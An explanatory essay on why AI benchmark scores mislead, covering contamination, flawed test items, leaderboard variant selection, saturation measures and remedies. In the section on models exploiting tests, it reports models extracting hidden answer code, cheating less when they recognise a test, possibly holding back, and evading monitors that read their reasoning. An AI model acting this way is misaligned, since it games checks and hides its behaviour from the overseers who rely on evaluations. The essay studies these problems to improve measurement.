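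OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flawed problems had tests that required something not stated in the problem description, such as a function with a particular name.

Very high scores on this benchmark are suspicious because about 82 of its 500 problems were flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of those would score 83.6%, so Claude Fable 5's 95.0% means that it passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the original repairs. GPT-5.2 seems to have memorized at least one, because its reasoning included the name of a parameter that the problem didn't mention and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI no longer reports scores on this benchmark.

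Measuring how many points contamination adds to a score requires new questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned more than 1,000 new problems and matched them to GSM8K's on features such as the number of steps and how often people got them right. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, and models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K questions tended to lose more. The strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Leaked questions can therefore inflate some models' scores by several points and others' hardly at all.

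### Training on look-alike tasks

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data and still train for the test. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to a prompt, and the votes determine the models' ratings. Users write new prompts every day, so a model can't just memorize them, but many resemble earlier prompts that developers have collected. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

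To measure how much such data helps, they trained versions of one model on a fixed budget and varied only the share of data that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve performance on other tasks.

This gain has some value, since Arena users write real requests and presumably benefit from answers they prefer. But a reader who saw only the doubled win rate would greatly overestimate how much the model's general ability had improved.

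### Publishing the best of many variants

The Arena also let some developers test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its 2025 release of Llama 4. They then tried the method by entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

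Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 could be due to chance. With the same margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would get a rating about 21 points too high on average, enough to gain several places on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Real variants differ from each other, so some of that gap may reflect a better model, and picking the better version is ordinary engineering. But the published rating also includes luck, and nobody outside the company can separate luck from quality without knowing how many variants it tried. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but a rival could easily repeat the experiment with identical copies.

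### Saturation

To measure how far benchmarks have saturated, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, on each of 60 text benchmarks. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

and SE is the standard error of the difference. S is 1 when the scores are tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was at least 0.7, which they classify as high.

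That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. On a 500-question test where the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 75%, using the square root (about 22) gives S = 0.85, or high saturation. Using all 500 questions gives S = 0.03, or low saturation. When they recalculated their results with the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order from most to least saturated changed little. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for the number that are saturated.

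The index also can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one they all fail. If the top five models all score 5%, S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and the next generation of models may end it.

Even true saturation may apply to only one test setup. GPT-6 Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup, but in the standard setup a better model could still score well above it.

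### Models that exploit or recognise a test

Models as well as developers can distort a score, because a model rewarded in training for high scores may take shortcuts of its own. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work without cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

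A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra had. The rate was already high for GPT-6 Astra. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from that model at high reasoning effort.

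A model's awareness of being tested matters if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The work took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

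A difference of that size would be enough to distort a trend. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of tasks when it thinks the work is real and in 7% when it recognises a test:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Cheating rate in testing | Cheating rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 34% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 34% |
| 80% | 12.4% | 34% |
| 100% | 7% | 34% |

If each new version of a model recognised more tests, the measured rate of harmful behaviour would fall from year to year while users saw no improvement. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments that found a bias in this direction. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it.

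A test of ability could err in either direction, because a model might make an unusual effort on something that looks like a test, or it might hold back. When GPT-6.2's results on some biology tests fell slightly, Mowshowitz raised the possibility that the model had held back, but he offered no evidence that it had.

Testers mainly detect a model's awareness of being tested by looking for remarks about it in the model's reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects this to get harder as more capable models become better at concealing what they have noticed. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was already better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A drop in such remarks would therefore not be reassuring.

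Running the same task with and without signs of a test is more informative than counting how often a model seems aware of being tested, because it measures the effect on behaviour directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for counting awareness without measuring this effect. Anthropic reported that awareness seemed to influence a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but said little about how the choices changed.

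### Private and fresh questions

Keeping questions private makes it harder for a model to memorize them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and advise against relying on privacy alone. But they had only four private benchmarks, so their finding is weak evidence that privacy doesn't help. Even if none of the four had been saturated, that would have been only weak evidence that privacy helps. If privacy made no difference and every benchmark had the same 29-in-60 chance of being saturated, all four would still escape saturation about 7% of the time.

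Privacy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the problems and tests were public, whereas users of a secret benchmark have to trust its owner's answer key. The questions may not stay secret either, since testing a company's model over the Internet sends them to that company, so the tester would need an agreement that the company won't record them. OpenAI recommends private tasks written by professionals and graded by trained people, as in GDPval, but concedes that they take a lot of resources.

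Writing new questions for each round protects against memorization even if the old ones leak. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the software vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI built a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months and reported a substantial gain on that version too.

When a benchmark's questions are replaced each year, scores from different years are no longer comparable. If the best model scores 60% in 2026 and another scores 60% on new questions in 2027, there may have been no progress, or the new questions may be harder. Testers can find out by running the 2026 model on the 2027 questions. If it scores 48%, the newer model is 12 points ahead on the same test. Testers therefore have to secure access to old models before developers withdraw them. They could instead repeat some secret questions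 every year, but each repetition is another chance for those questions to leak.

### Several tests and a rule for retiring them

Checking whether a gain also appears on other tests can expose training for one test, as it did in the Arena experiment, but only if the tests have different weaknesses. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which also takes its tasks from the history of software projects. OpenAI later noted that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

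OpenAI then audited the replacement and found that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken, as The Decoder reports, so it withdrew the recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records. Agreement between the two benchmarks would have been poor evidence of better programming. A test with privately written tasks, or one in which the software's maintainers judge the repairs, would have been better to pair with either benchmark, though more expensive.

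Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark. Designers might, for example, commit to dropping a test from headline comparisons if the top five models are statistically tied near the ceiling in two successive rounds, or if an audit finds faults in more than 5% of the questions. Without a rule set in advance, a developer may defend or criticize a test depending on whether its own model leads. Requiring the tie to be near the ceiling keeps a very hard test from being dropped just because every model is still failing it.

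Audits should include problems that models get right. OpenAI chose the 138 problems it audited from those that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct fixes but unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect ones. A random sample would reveal both types of faulty test, although engineers would spend much of their time reviewing problems with nothing wrong.

Retiring a test interrupts the record that researchers use to study long-term trends. Testers can reduce this loss by running several models on both the old and the new test before switching. They can also keep the old test as a minimum standard, since a sudden drop on a test that models had mastered would show that something had broken.

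### Registering predictions and submissions

Selective reporting is easiest to prevent before the results exist. A developer could register the model, setup, number of attempts, benchmarks and expected score before testing. Singh and colleagues similarly propose that the Arena permanently publish every submitted variant's score and set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time.

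A company that doesn't want to reveal an unreleased model could deposit a sealed registration with a third party, who would open it at launch. But nobody can force a company to register the tests it runs on its own computers, so the rule works best for leaderboards and outside testers who control access to the questions.

Predictions by outsiders show whether a result was a surprise. If forecasters predicted 45% and the model scores 70%, they can't claim afterwards that they expected the higher score. But a forecaster who allows for contamination may accurately predict an inflated score, so a successful forecast doesn't show that the benchmark measures the right ability.

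### The objection to a prominent AGI score

The forecasting platform Metaculus once considered an annual event that would have combined several of these remedies. It would have tested the most general AI systems available on new tasks each year, without telling developers what the tasks were, and publicised the results widely. Forecasters would have predicted the scores in advance.

One commenter worried that the event could do more harm than good. The commenter argued that people are good at making numbers go up, so a famous benchmark would push developers to raise their scores and make AI advance faster. At least three people at or associated with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, shared this concern, all with weak confidence. Metaculus called the concern valid and said it should not go ahead without carefully considering the consequences, probably with the help of forecasts,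 and consulting several disinterested parties.

This objection applies when a benchmark is good enough that developers can raise their scores only by building more general systems, because publicity then rewards them for doing so. If they merely learn the test, the score becomes misleading, but AI doesn't advance any faster. Fixing a benchmark's measurement problems could therefore have the drawback of speeding up AI development.

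The case for the event is that people need a common measure to plan around. Metaculus hoped it would help researchers agree on the current state of AI, and that questions with answers after one year would let forecasters learn from their mistakes. A commenter there suggested that the score could serve as a fire alarm, a visible sign that it was time to respond to AGI. Governments have a similar need, because without an independent measure they depend largely on developers' own figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of whether it has reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

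The objection is weaker for abilities that developers already compete on. OpenAI put its results in mathematics, cybersecurity and ARC-AGI-3 in the first paragraph of its GPT-6 Astra announcement, and customers pay for better models whether or not anyone publishes another score, so one more mathematics test would probably change little. A prominent test of long-term memory or learning on the job could matter more, because it would direct attention to abilities that may still separate current systems from AGI. Those are also the abilities that forecasters and governments most need information about.

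For such abilities, testers could give detailed results to governments and a few independent researchers, and publish only broad levels after a delay. Developers would then have less of a target to compete over. But outside forecasters would get slower and vaguer feedback, and most people would have to trust results they couldn't check.
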